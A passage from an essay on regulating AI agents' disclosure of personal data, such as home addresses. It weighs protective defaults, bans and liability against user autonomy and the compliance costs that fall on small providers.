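Rules that only provide compensation are poorly suited to cases where a stranger has learned where someone lives, because money cannot undo the disclosure. These rules still matter because providers may prevent future disclosures to avoid paying. Even a default or a ban works only if the agent follows it.

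An ordinary protective default would not have covered Robb, because it applies only when people do nothing and he chose "always allow". The default has to remain in place after a user grants a broad permission, so that sharing the address requires a separate choice. For someone who sells 20 things a year, confirming each disclosure at 16 seconds would take about five minutes a year. Someone who sells ten things a week would spend more than two hours a year on it and might sensibly turn the question off. A default that users can turn off, combined with liability if the agent ignores the setting, seems a better balance than a ban.

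### What the duties would take away

Some people want an agent because it acts without asking. A law that made it stop before every payment or message would most harm people who struggle with screens. They would have to go without the agent or ask a relative to answer the prompts, which could reveal more of their private lives than using the agent would. Solove argues that if the law overrode every badly informed choice, people would rarely be free to make their own. Regulators may also be too cautious, because the public hears about a leaked address but not about a useful product that never went on sale.

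The objection that legal rules restrict the user's freedom is very strong against bans on what an agent may do for her. It is weaker against a default that she can change with one deliberate choice, and it has hardly any force against a ban on using her diagnosis to sell her things, since the agent works just as well without that use. It doesn't apply to rules that protect guests and partners who never agreed to anything, because respect for the user's freedom cannot justify risks that she imposes on them.

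New legal duties may burden small companies more than large ones. If lawyers, audits and record-keeping cost $2 million a year, that is two cents per user for a provider with 100 million users and $40 per user for one with 50,000. Licensing could be an even greater burden, because a small nonprofit with a strict privacy agent might wait months for approval while a large company's lenient agent was already widely installed. But exempting small companies altogether would be a mistake, since a home address leaked by a start-up is just as sensitive. Regulators could apply the same defaults and bans to every provider, because these are fairly cheap to follow, and require licensing and outside audits only for providers with millions of users or access to locks and bank accounts.
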